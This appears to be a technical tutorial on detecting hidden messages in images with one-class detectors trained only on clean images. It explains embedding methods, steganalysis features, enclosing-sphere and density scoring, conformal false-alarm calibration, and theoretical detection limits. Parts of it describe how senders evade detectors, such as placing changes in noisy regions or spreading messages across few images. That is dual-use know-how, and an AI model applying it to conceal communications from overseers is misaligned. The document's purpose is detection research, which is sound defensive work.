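# Detecting hidden messages in images with detectors trained only on clean images

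## Hidden messages in images and how detectors look for them

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph, so that viewers have no reason to suspect it is there. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not conceal that it exists. Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages. It usually aims only to determine whether an image carries one, since recovering the text is a separate and harder job. To build most detectors, researchers collect clean images, hide messages in copies of them with known software, and train a program to tell the originals from the copies. One-class detectors learn from the clean images alone and flag whatever does not resemble them. They might catch a hiding method that nobody has published, but they can also flag clean images that look unusual for other reasons.

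### Changing values by one

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 255 for white. The simplest way to hide a text in it is to overwrite the last binary digit of each number, its least significant bit. Even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1, so the sender makes each pixel even or odd according to the next bit of the message. With four neighbouring pixels and the message 1100, the result is:

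| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 142 | 143 | 141 | 144 |
| Message bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after | 143 | 143 | 140 | 144 |

The receiver reads the values back as odd, odd, even, even. Only two pixels had to change, because about half the pixels in any image are already odd or even as needed. Each change is one step, or 0.4% of the range from black to white. Sensor noise makes neighbouring pixels in a photo of a plain wall differ by that much anyway, so a viewer won't notice the change. Lyu and Farid (2006) estimate in *Steganalysis Using Higher-Order Image Statistics* that an uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels can hold about 100,000 characters. Such an image has 921,600 colour values, so storing one bit in each gives room for 115,200 eight-bit characters.

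An image before data is hidden in it is the cover, or clean image. The image afterwards is the stego image, and the amount of hidden data is the payload. The sender and receiver normally also share a secret key, which controls the embedding (Wu, 2019, *Steganographer Identification*).

Overwriting the last bit can only raise an even value or lower an odd one, so 142 can become 143 and 143 can become 142, but neither can become 141. In a heavily loaded image, the number of pixels at 142 therefore moves closer to the number at 143, which a simple count can detect. A variant called LSB matching avoids this by randomly adding or subtracting one whenever the last bit doesn't match the message. *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) treats the result as a faint independent signal added to the image. Newer methods also choose where to make changes. They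 assign each possible change a penalty based on its surroundings, then use a code that embeds the whole message with close to the lowest total penalty. The changes end up mostly in areas that are already noisy, such as grass, hair and gravel.

Most images online are JPEG files. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from the flat average of the block to the finest ripple. Compression then divides every coefficient by an entry in a table and rounds the result, which sets most of the fine-ripple coefficients to zero. The file stores these rounded coefficients instead of pixels, and hiding a message in it means changing them, typically by one.

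Because the zeros hold so little of the picture, researchers measure payload in bits per coefficient that is non-zero after rounding (bpnc). Many papers also leave out the coefficient for each block's average and call the unit "bpnzac". If a photograph has 50,000 non-zero coefficients, a payload of 0.1 bpnc is 5,000 bits, or 625 characters, about the length of a short paragraph.

### What features measure

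A detector has to find changes of one unit in picture content that varies by dozens of units. The standard method is to predict each pixel from its neighbours and work with the difference between the predicted and actual values, called the residual. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) computes it with a common filter, which adds twice the sum of the four side neighbours, subtracts the four corner neighbours and four times the centre, and divides the result by four.

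A patch of smoothly brightening sky might have the pixel rows 100, 102, 104, then 101, 103, 105, then 102, 104, 106. The centre pixel's side neighbours add up to 412, and so do the corners. The filter gives (2 × 412 − 412 − 4 × 103) / 4 = 0, so it removes the sky. If a sender raises the centre from 103 to 104, the filter gives −1, which is the full size of the hidden change with none of the sky's brightness mixed in.

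Real photographs are noisy, so their residuals are rarely zero, and a single −1 doesn't prove that an image hides a message. Detectors instead use statistics computed over hundreds of thousands of pixels, such as how widely the residuals spread and how closely each one follows its neighbour. Each of these statistics is called a feature. Lyu and Farid computed 432 features per image. For some of these, they split the image into bands of coarse and fine detail, predicted the strength of each detail from those around it, and recorded the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the prediction errors. Pevný and colleagues tabulated how likely each difference between adjacent pixels is to follow another.

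For JPEG files a much-used set is PF-274, after Pevný and Fridrich, which Wu lists as PEV-274. It consists of 274 statistics of the rounded coefficients:

- 66 count how often the values from −5 to 5 occur, over the whole image and at five particular positions in the block.
- 99 record how each of those values is distributed over nine positions.
- 25 count which pairs of values turn up at the same position in neighbouring blocks.
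- 3 measure the jumps from block to block.
- 81 describe how the difference between two adjacent coefficients depends on the difference before it.

PF-274 also predicts and subtracts, but it works on the statistics themselves. The software decompresses the image, crops it by a few pixels so that the 8-by-8 grid no longer lines up, and compresses it again with the same table. The cropped copy looks almost the same, but the misaligned grid removes most traces of the embedding. The copy's statistics therefore approximate the cover's, and the features are the differences between the statistics of the image and those of the copy.

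"Rich" feature sets are far larger. Fridrich and Kodovský (2012), in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, ran many different filters over the image and combined the joint statistics of neighbouring residuals from all of them. *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a code collection from Binghamton University's DDE Lab, includes their set, which has 34,671 numbers per image, and a set for JPEG files with 22,510. A larger set helps when a detector trains on stego images, because training picks out the few hundred or few thousand numbers that change when someone hides a message. Clean images alone don't show which numbers those are, and much of the variation in a long list of features comes from cameras and scenes, so it is not clear that a longer list is better for a one-class detector.

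Neural networks learn their own filters, but they too work from noise residuals. They perform best on the hardest cases, according to *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2024).

### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector exploits a flaw peculiar to one known hiding method, such as the drift between pixel values 142 and 143. It can be very accurate, but it is useless once the sender switches to LSB matching. Lyu and Farid counted more than 100 free programs for hiding messages in 2006 and concluded that large-scale searches needed more general detectors.

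A two-class detector trains on clean images and on stego images from one or more known methods, and learns a boundary between the two groups in feature space. It can detect messages hidden by similar methods. How well it detects messages hidden by other methods is uncertain, because, as Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024) note in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, different methods shift an image's features in different directions, and different payloads shift them by different distances.

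A one-class detector is trained only on clean images. It describes the region that their features occupy and flags images that fall outside it. Lyu and Farid, for example, enclosed the features of clean images in a few spheres.

In the language of statistics, let x be the list of features of one image, and let P0 be the distribution of x among covers. The one-class detector chooses between two hypotheses:

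- H0: x follows the cover distribution P0.
- H1: x does not follow P0.

A two-class detector has the same H0, but its H1 is that x follows P1, the distribution of the stego images in its training set. The one-class H1 doesn't specify a hiding method or payload, so it can cover unknown methods. It also covers images from unfamiliar cameras, heavily filtered images and screenshots. Rejecting H0 therefore shows that an image is unusual, but someone still has to find out why. The detector can also miss hidden messages, because a method that leaves all the chosen features unchanged satisfies H0 however much it hides.

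### Counting the errors

A detector gives each image a score, which is higher for stranger images, and flags those above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lyu and Farid kept the false-alarm rate just under 1%, or up to 80 of the 8,000 clean images in a test. The detection rate, or power, is the share of stego images the detector flags. At the same false-alarm rate, Lyu and Farid's best two-class detector flagged 78.2% of stego images filled to capacity and 7.8% of those filled to a twentieth of capacity.

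Neither rate is informative alone, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues write in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* that an analyst can tolerate a missed message, but a false alarm has serious consequences.

The builders of a one-class detector can set its false-alarm rate using only clean images held back from training. Measuring its detection rate requires stego images, so they have to pick a method and a payload to test against. Any published detection rate therefore describes performance on the methods the testers chose, and is little evidence of how well the detector finds the unknown methods it was built to catch.

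Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve that shows the trade-off, and the area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen stego image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three clean images score 1, 2 and 4 and three stego images score 3, 5 and 6, the stego image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

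A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at low false-alarm rates. Suppose one clean image in ten scores above every stego image and the other nine score below all of them. The AUC is 0.9, but at any false-alarm rate under 10% the detector detects no stego images.

Papers on two-class detectors often report the average of the false-alarm and missed-message rates, at the threshold where that average is lowest. An average of 0% means perfect detection, and 50% is equivalent to random guessing.

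### When the source changes

P0 is not the distribution of all innocent images, which nobody can sample. It is the distribution for some cover source. Mallet and colleagues define a cover source as the full chain of steps that produces an image, with their order and settings: the camera, its sensitivity, the editing software, the compression. Cover-source mismatch is the loss of accuracy when a detector meets images from a source it was not trained on. (Mallet and colleagues reserve the term for the difference between the sources, and call the loss the mismatch "problem".)

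A detector can become much less accurate on images from a camera it wasn't trained on. Giboulot and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs from a Nikon D610, and it erred on 1.6% of new images from that camera but 44.3% of images from a Canon EOS 500D. Some of the Canon error reflects a noisier camera, since a network trained on Canon images still erred on 16.8%. The mismatch between cameras accounts for the remaining 27.5 percentage points.

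Changing only the software that processes an image can raise a detector's error even more. Camera sensors record one colour per pixel, and a program fills in the other two. Giboulot and colleagues kept the same Canon camera, sensitivity setting and scenes but changed this program, and the detector's error rose from 0.1% to 49.5%.

Noise in a raw sensor reading is independent from pixel to pixel, but processing correlates neighbouring pixels. Denoising makes neighbouring residuals rise and fall together, while sharpening makes them move in opposite directions. A hidden message changes the same fine statistics, but usually by much less than processing does.

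The problem also occurs with photographs from ordinary users. In 2026, Abecidan and colleagues took images from three Flickr accounts. For two of them, one belonging to a Sony user and the other to a Canon user, the error was 1% when training and test images matched. When the training images shared only the JPEG table with the test images, the error rose by 37 percentage points for the Sony and 45 for the Canon. A program that learned to imitate each user's unknown processing reduced this increase to 7–9 points for the Sony, but only to 24–27 for the Canon.

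Even the analyst's own software can cause the mismatch. In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme computed features with two versions of the same JPEG library. Training with version 7 and testing with version 6b raised the average error from about 30% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In the reverse direction the average error hardly changed, because a fall in missed messages offset a rise in false alarms from 29% to 44%.

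On images from a new source, a two-class detector can miss more messages or raise more false alarms. A one-class detector is especially prone to false alarms because an image from a new source violates H0 even if it contains no message. Unless the new source resembles the old one in the chosen features, the detector correctly rejects H0 and therefore flags a clean image.

### An image, a sender or a generator

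The methods so far test single images, but detection can also aim to identify users who send hidden messages. Suppose each user posts 100 clean images and a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, 63% of these innocent users will have at least one flagged image, so accusing everyone with a flagged image is useless. Wu instead describes treating each user's images as a set, measuring the distances between sets, and looking for the user whose set is far from the rest. Guilty users may mix stego images with many clean ones, so the comparison has to detect a shift in only part of a set.

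The third candidate is a generator, a program that produces images from scratch. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* examines AI-generated images as covers, on the reasoning that they are so varied that mismatch helps the sender. But if an investigator has a trusted copy of the generator, a version believed to be unaltered, P0 is the distribution of that copy's outputs, and the investigator can draw as many samples from it as the test requires, with the same settings and file format. H0 is the hypothesis that the deployed generator's outputs follow P0. H1 is as open as before, so it would include a software update or a different JPEG library as well as a hidden message.

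## How a detector learns from clean images alone

One-class detectors differ mainly in their scoring rules, the formulas that measure how strange an image is. The same procedure can set each detector's threshold.

### The smallest enclosing sphere

With 274 features, each image is a point in a 274-dimensional space. A simple way to describe the clean images is to draw a sphere around their points and flag any image whose point falls outside it. In the doctoral thesis *One-class classification*, Tax (2001) looks for the smallest such sphere, because a larger one would include more space where unknown outliers might fall. Lyu and Farid applied the same idea to hidden messages in *Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines*.

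If the sphere had to contain every training image, one badly overexposed photograph could double its radius. The method therefore lets some images fall outside, at a price:

minimise r² + (1/nν) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ r² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training image i

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is the list of features of image i, c is the centre of the sphere and r is its radius. The function φ transforms the features, though for now it can leave them unchanged. The slack ξᵢ is zero for an image inside the sphere. For an image outside, it is the amount by which the squared distance from the centre exceeds r². The constant ν, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily slack is penalised.

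The parameter ν also sets the share of training images left outside the sphere. Suppose n is 1,000 and ν is 0.01, so that nν is 10 and each unit of slack adds 0.1 to the total being minimized. Shrinking r² by one unit lowers the first term by 1 and raises the slack term by 0.1 for every image outside. With 6 images outside, the slack term rises by only 0.6, so the sphere should shrink. With 15 outside, it rises by 1.5, so the sphere should grow. The two effects balance at 10 images, which is 1% of the training set.

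To find the centre, the method attaches a weight αᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each image's constraint. Setting the derivatives of the combined expression to zero gives three conditions:

- The weights add up to 1.
- The centre is the weighted average of the training images, c = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ).
- Each weight lies between 0 and 1/(nν).

Substituting these back removes r, c and the slacks, and leaves a problem in the weights alone:

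minimise Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xᵢ)

This is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software can solve. Images strictly inside the sphere get a weight of zero, images outside get the maximum of 1/(nν), and images on the surface can get anything in between. Since the weights add up to 1, at most nν images can have the maximum weight, so the share outside never exceeds ν. The sphere depends only on the images with non-zero weights, which are called support vectors.

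### Bending the boundary

The features of clean images rarely fill a round region. Features that rise and fall together, for instance, form a long thin cloud, and a sphere around it encloses a lot of empty space. To deal with this, the transformation φ maps the features into a space with more dimensions, where a sphere corresponds to a curved boundary around the original points.

The calculation never needs φ itself. It uses only products of the form φ(x)·φ(y), so a formula that gives the product directly is enough. Such a formula is a kernel. The Gaussian kernel is

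k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

It measures similarity. Two images with identical features get 1, two images a distance s apart get 0.37, and two images 2s apart get 0.02. The squared distance of a new image x from the centre becomes

‖φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, and the last term is the same for every new image, so only the middle term varies. The middle term is a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the support vectors, and the detector flags the image if that sum is too low.

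*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, describes a closely related method. They looked for a simple region of feature space that a new point would fall outside with probability at most ν, a value chosen in advance. Their method separates the transformed points from the origin with a plane instead of enclosing them in a sphere. A Gaussian kernel places every transformed image at distance 1 from the origin, so the plane and the sphere both cut off a cap of the same surface and give the same boundary.

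The boundary depends strongly on the width s. Tax shows that when s is very large, the boundary becomes an ordinary sphere again. When s is smaller than the typical distance between neighbouring images, the boundary splits into a small separate region around each training image, and the detector rejects everything between these regions. In one experiment, Tax trained a detector on 50 points from a banana-shaped cloud and tested it on 250 new points from the same cloud. The detector rejected every new point at the smallest widths and about 6% of them at the largest.

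The share of training images that became support vectors closely followed the share of new points rejected, because support vectors are the images that hold the boundary in place. Retraining without one shrinks the region, so the detector would usually reject the missing image. It would still accept a missing image from inside the boundary, since removing that image changes nothing. The share of support vectors therefore estimates the false-alarm rate on new clean images, and it can be well above ν. Tax uses this estimate to choose s, widening the kernel until few enough images are support vectors.

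A builder can therefore tune the detector without stego images, but only for false alarms. Many combinations of ν and s give the same false-alarm rate but very different boundaries, and a builder cannot tell from clean images which boundary would catch the most messages. Kassab and Alexandre (2008), in *Incremental data-driven learning of a novelty detection model for one-class classification*, complain that ν is unintuitive to set and strongly affects performance. A builder could choose the settings that work best on stego images from a known program, but then the detector would no longer be learning from clean images alone.

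### Several spheres

Clean images can also form separate groups, such as smooth studio portraits and noisy night scenes. One sphere around both groups includes the gap between them, and a stego portrait might fall into that gap. Lyu and Farid therefore covered the clean images with several spheres, using this procedure:

1. Choose a number of spheres, M, and divide the images into M groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that groups points around shared averages.
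2. Fit one enclosing sphere to each group.
3. Move each image to the group whose sphere has the nearest centre.
4. Fit the spheres again, and repeat until no image changes group.

A new image passes as clean if it falls inside any of the spheres.

They fitted between one and six spheres to 32,000 photographs, with 216 features per photograph, and tested them on another 8,000 clean photographs. More spheres caught more messages, but beyond four the false-alarm rate rose considerably. With many small spheres, the boundary starts to follow the accidents of the training set, and new clean images fall through the gaps. A builder can see this happening with held-back clean images, so choosing M doesn't require stego images either. (The detection rates belong with the other laboratory tests on photographs.)

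A detector can also use clustering without spheres, scoring each image by its distance from the nearest cluster average. Tax compares this method, k-means, with k-centres, which places its centres to minimise the largest distance between any training image and its nearest centre. K-means minimises the average squared distance instead, so a few strange training images affect it less.

### Estimating how common an image is

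Another approach is to estimate how densely clean images populate each part of feature space and flag images that land where the density is low. The simplest version assumes that the features follow a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average clean image, adjusted for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With 274 features, this requires estimating 274 averages and 37,675 variances and covariances. With the 34,671 features of the rich model for uncompressed images, the number of variances and covariances rises to about 600 million.

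A Parzen density estimate makes no assumption about the overall shape. It places a small Gaussian bump on every training image and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, hI)

In this formula N is the Gaussian density centred on training image xᵢ, and h sets its width, which is the same in every direction. An image near many training images gets a high density, and one far from all of them gets a density close to zero. The Gaussian-kernel detector is similar, since it also adds up similarities to training images. Tax shows that the two methods coincide when the kernel width is very small, because every training image becomes a support vector with the same weight. At moderate widths the support vector method keeps only the images near the edge of the training data. The Parzen estimate keeps all of them, so it has to compute the distance from each new image to every training image.

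Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to estimate a density at all. Tax cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's argument that, when data are limited, one shouldn't solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. A detector needs only the edge of the clean region, and the full density is much harder to estimate, especially in many dimensions. Density methods also need training images in realistic proportions, while a boundary method can work with any collection that covers the range of clean images. But Tax expects density methods to do well given a large and typical sample, and with them, lowering the threshold always removes the rarest images first.

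Density methods that use one global threshold work poorly when clean images are packed closely in one region and spread out in another, because a gap that is normal in the sparse region would be suspicious in the dense one. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. They argued that being an outlier is often better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no property.

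*Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevný, 2014), a report on joint work with Andrew Ker, gives the formula in three steps. The formula uses the distance d(p, q) between points p and q, and a chosen number of neighbours, k.

- The reachability distance of p from q is the larger of d(p, q) and the distance from q to its own k-th nearest neighbour. This stops very small distances from producing enormous densities.
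- The local reachability density of p, written lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance of p from its k nearest neighbours.
- The local outlier factor of p is the average of lrd(q) over those neighbours, divided by lrd(p).

A value near 1 means p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means it is more isolated than they are.

Suppose there is only one feature, k is 2, and five clean images have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new image has the value 7. Its two nearest neighbours are 4 and 3, at distances 3 and 4, so its average reachability distance is 3.5. The average for each of those neighbours is 1.5, so the new image's local outlier factor is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. Now suppose the clean values are 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112, and the new image has the value 115. It is again 3 units from the nearest clean image, but its average reachability distance is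 6 and each neighbour's is 4.5. Its factor is only about 1.3, because the clean images in that region are also 3 units apart.

Pevný applied the formula to senders instead of single images, and measured the distance between two senders' sets of images using the maximum mean discrepancy.

### Neural networks

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer with few units. This narrow layer forces the network to rely on regularities in the training data. If an input lacks those regularities, the copy should be poor, so the score is the squared difference between the input and the copy. The width of the layer is hard to choose. Tax points out that if the layer can represent the whole feature space, the network copies everything equally well and the score can't separate outliers from clean data. Kassab and Alexandre add that on noisy data,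 where the scores of outliers and clean data overlap, setting the threshold requires a few examples of outliers.

An autoencoder that works on pixels is poorly suited to detecting hidden messages. Its narrow layer keeps large shapes and discards fine noise, so the copying error is high for any noisy photograph, with or without a hidden message. Giving the network residuals or features instead of pixels makes more sense, although it still has to learn which small deviations are normal.

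A normalising flow is a density method. It is a network f that can run in both directions and that learns to turn the features of clean images into plain Gaussian noise. The density of an image then has an exact formula:

log p(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how likely the output would be as Gaussian noise. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x. A flow can fit far more complicated distributions than a single Gaussian can, but it can also assign high densities to images unlike any in its training set.

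Deep one-class networks keep the enclosing sphere but replace the fixed kernel with a learned transformation. Training pulls the outputs for all clean images towards one centre, and an image's score is the squared distance of its output from that centre. A network can meet this objective trivially by outputting the centre for every image, so designers have to prevent this by restricting the network or adding a further training task. Even without a complete collapse, training favours discarding anything that varies among clean images, and faint noise is easy to discard.

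### Setting the false-alarm rate

None of these scores comes with a reliable cut-off. For example, a simpler relative of the local outlier factor divides a point's distance to its nearest neighbour by that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour. Tax tested a seemingly reasonable rule, flagging points whose ratio exceeds 1, on points spread evenly over two dimensions. It rejected 36% of new points from the same distribution.

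Developers can set the detector's threshold by scoring clean images held back from training and choosing a quantile of those scores. With 1,000 held-back images and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags any new image that scores above the tenth-highest of them. The training images score too low to be used for this, because the detector was fitted to them.

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number. If there are m held-back clean images, then

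p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new score) / (m + 1)

If m is 999 and four clean images score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags images with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the guarantee that, for a clean image, the chance that p is at most t is no greater than t, for any t. (The paper reverses the comparison of scores, because its low scores mark outliers.) If the new image comes from the same source as the held-back ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it takes one of the top ten places out of 1,000 is 1%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, the number of features or the algorithm that produced the score.

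The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number would still satisfy it, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would catch only 1% of stego images. Calibration controls false alarms, while the detection rate depends on the features and the scoring rule, within some limits that apply to every detector.

The guarantee also needs the new image and the held-back images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of seeing that collection. Independent draws from one cover source are exchangeable. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on designing objects with generative models, restates this condition and adds that the scoring rule must be trained independently of the held-back data. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera breaks exchangeability, and the guarantee then puts no limit on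 the false-alarm rate. Collecting more images from the same cameras doesn't fix this, because even ten thousand photographs from 20 cameras reveal little about a 21st. Statisticians have extended the method to some changes of source by reweighting the clean data, but calculating the weights requires knowing how the new source differs from the old one.

A very low false-alarm rate requires many clean images, even when they come from the right source. With m held-back images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 of them. With exactly 9,999, the detector flags only images that score above all of them, so the threshold depends on a single extreme image.

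The guarantee is an average over all the sets of clean images the builder might have collected. For any one set, the actual false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than the target. According to Bates and colleagues, this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where m is the number of images in the set and ℓ is the target rate times m + 1, rounded down. With 9,999 images and a target of 1 in 10,000, ℓ is 1, and the probability that the actual rate is more than twice the target is about 14%. With 99,999 images, ℓ is 10 and that probability falls to about 0.5%.

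A builder who has only one set of clean images may want a stronger guarantee. Bates and colleagues show how to raise the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every threshold for that set. The detector then catches somewhat fewer hidden messages. At 90% confidence with 1,000 clean images, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. By the same formula, a p-value of 1 in 10,000 would require about 46,000 clean images instead of 9,999.

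Combining evidence from many images creates a further problem. All of their p-values depend on the same held-back set, so if that set contains unusually low scores, every new image looks a little more suspicious than it should. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many test images as held-back images, and large numbers of both, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of held-back sets, it exceeds 71%. With ten times as many held-back images as test images, their formula gives 5.8%, so a large clean set mostly solves the problem. They also give a corrected version of Fisher's test and prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged images, still works on average.

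### The cost of irrelevant features

A one-class detector is trained without examples of hidden messages, so it can't learn which features a message will change and has to check all of them. The resulting loss of accuracy is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the features of clean images are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden message raises only one of them, by 3 standard deviations.

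If the analyst knows which feature to test, and in which direction, the calculation takes two steps:

1. A clean image exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on that feature 1% of the time, so 2.33 is the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%.
2. Stego images average 3 on that feature. One of them exceeds 2.33 unless its own random variation is below −0.67, and a Gaussian variable stays above −0.67 in 75% of cases.

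The detection rate is therefore 75%.

If the analyst doesn't know which feature matters, they can measure the distance from the average clean image over all 274 features. The squared distance is the sum of the 274 squared features. Tax notes that for Gaussian data this sum follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per feature.

1. For clean images, the squared distance averages 274, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 274), or 23.4. It exceeds 331.4 in 1% of cases, so that is the threshold.
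2. The message adds 3², or 9, to the average, which becomes 283. The standard deviation becomes √(2 × (274 + 2 × 9)), or 24.2.
3. The threshold is still 2.0 standard deviations above the stego average. A Gaussian curve would put 2.3% of stego images beyond it. The actual distribution has a slightly longer upper tail, which brings the figure to 2.7%.

So the same message, at the same false-alarm rate, goes from a detection rate of 75% to about 3%. The decline begins with the first few irrelevant features:

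| Features in the distance test | Stego images caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 274 | 3% |
| 34,671 | 1.1% |

The first row is below 75% because a distance also counts deviations in the wrong direction. With 274 features, the distance test would catch 75% of stego images only if the message shifted the one feature it affects by 8.8 standard deviations.

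The detector could recover part of the loss by flagging an image when any single feature lies more than 4.13 standard deviations from its average. This rule also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it catches about 14% of stego images in this example. It would do worse than the distance test against a message that changes every feature a little. If a message shifted all 274 features by about half a standard deviation, the distance test would detect it 75% of the time, but few single features would stand out. The builder can't tell which rule is better without knowing how the message spreads its changes across the features.

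In practice, features are correlated, which can help the detector. Suppose two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.99 among clean images, and a message raises one of them by 0.5. Neither feature looks odd alone. But the difference between them normally has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the message shifts it by 3.5 standard deviations. Whitening exposes such shifts by transforming the features into uncorrelated combinations, each with a variance of 1. Pevný found that whitening worked best as preparation for comparing senders.

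Tax warns that whitening can magnify noise, because some combinations of features in high-dimensional data contain almost nothing else, and whitening rescales them to unit variance. Pevný therefore dropped the combinations with the smallest variances. This risks discarding evidence of a message, since a message could stand out in a combination that barely varies among clean images.

Irrelevant features also hurt detection in Pevný's work. When he replaced PF-274 with a richer set of 7,850 features, the search for guilty senders became less accurate. He attributes this to noise that accumulates over thousands of dimensions and that methods without labelled examples can't remove. He then used a set of example stego images to find combinations of features that rise with the payload but vary little among clean images, and ran the outlier detector only on those combinations. This often helped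 even when the sender used a different hiding method from the one in the examples. The outlier detector itself still needs no stego images, but the features it measures are now chosen using known hiding methods, so a new method that leaves those few combinations unchanged would go undetected.

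## What theory says such a detector can catch

A detector can use only the evidence that a hidden message leaves behind, whatever its features and scoring rule. That evidence is the difference between P0, the distribution of cover images, and P1, the distribution of stego images. If the two are nearly the same, every detector does badly, even one whose builder knows the hiding method.

### A ceiling on detection

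Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the difference with relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P0‖P1) = Σₓ P0(x) log₂(P0(x)/P1(x))

The sum runs over all possible images x. The logarithm measures how strongly an image points to "cover" rather than "stego", and D is its average over covers. D is zero only when the cover and stego distributions are identical. If 60% of covers have some property and 50% of stego images do, that property alone contributes 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), or 0.029 bits.

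A detector reduces an image to one of two answers, flag or pass. Processing data never increases relative entropy, so the detector's answers can't separate covers from stego images better than the images themselves do. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, so that 1 − β is the detection rate. If D(P0‖P1) is at most ε, then

α log₂(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/β) ≤ ε

If ε is 0.1 bit and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a detection rate of 10% makes the left side 0.01 × log₂(0.1) + 0.99 × log₂(1.1) = 0.103, slightly above the limit of 0.1. At a detection rate of 9.8% the left side equals 0.1, so no detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch more than 9.8% of these stego images. A detector with no false alarms can catch at most 1 − 2^(−0.1), or 6.7%.

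Actual detectors can fall far below this theoretical limit. In the earlier example, where a message shifts one of 274 Gaussian features by 3 standard deviations, the relative entropy is 6.5 bits and the formula limits the detection rate to 99%. The best test for that shift catches 75%, and a test based on the distance over all 274 features catches 3%.

### Evidence from many images

Relative entropy adds up over independent images. If each of a sender's images contributes 0.1 bit, ten of them contribute 1 bit, and the ceiling rises quickly:

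| Images from one sender | Total relative entropy | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 bit | 9.8% |
| 10 | 1 bit | 53% |
| 20 | 2 bits | 77% |
| 50 | 5 bits | 97% |

Here, a false alarm means accusing an innocent sender, and every image from a guilty sender carries a message. Senders can make detection much harder by hiding messages in only a small share of their images. When P0 and P1 are close, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between them. If only one image in ten carries a message, and the investigator can't tell which, the average difference falls to a tenth and the evidence per image to about a hundredth. The investigator then needs about 100 times as many images for the same ceiling.

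### The square root law

The same squared relationship limits how much a sender can hide. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves the simplest version of the square root law under three assumptions:

- A cover has n independent pixels, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
- A payload of m bits uses each pixel independently with probability m/n.
- A pixel that the payload uses is 1 with probability q, which differs from p.

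If m grows faster than √n, some detector's errors shrink towards zero as the image gets larger. If m grows more slowly, every detector's performance approaches random guessing.

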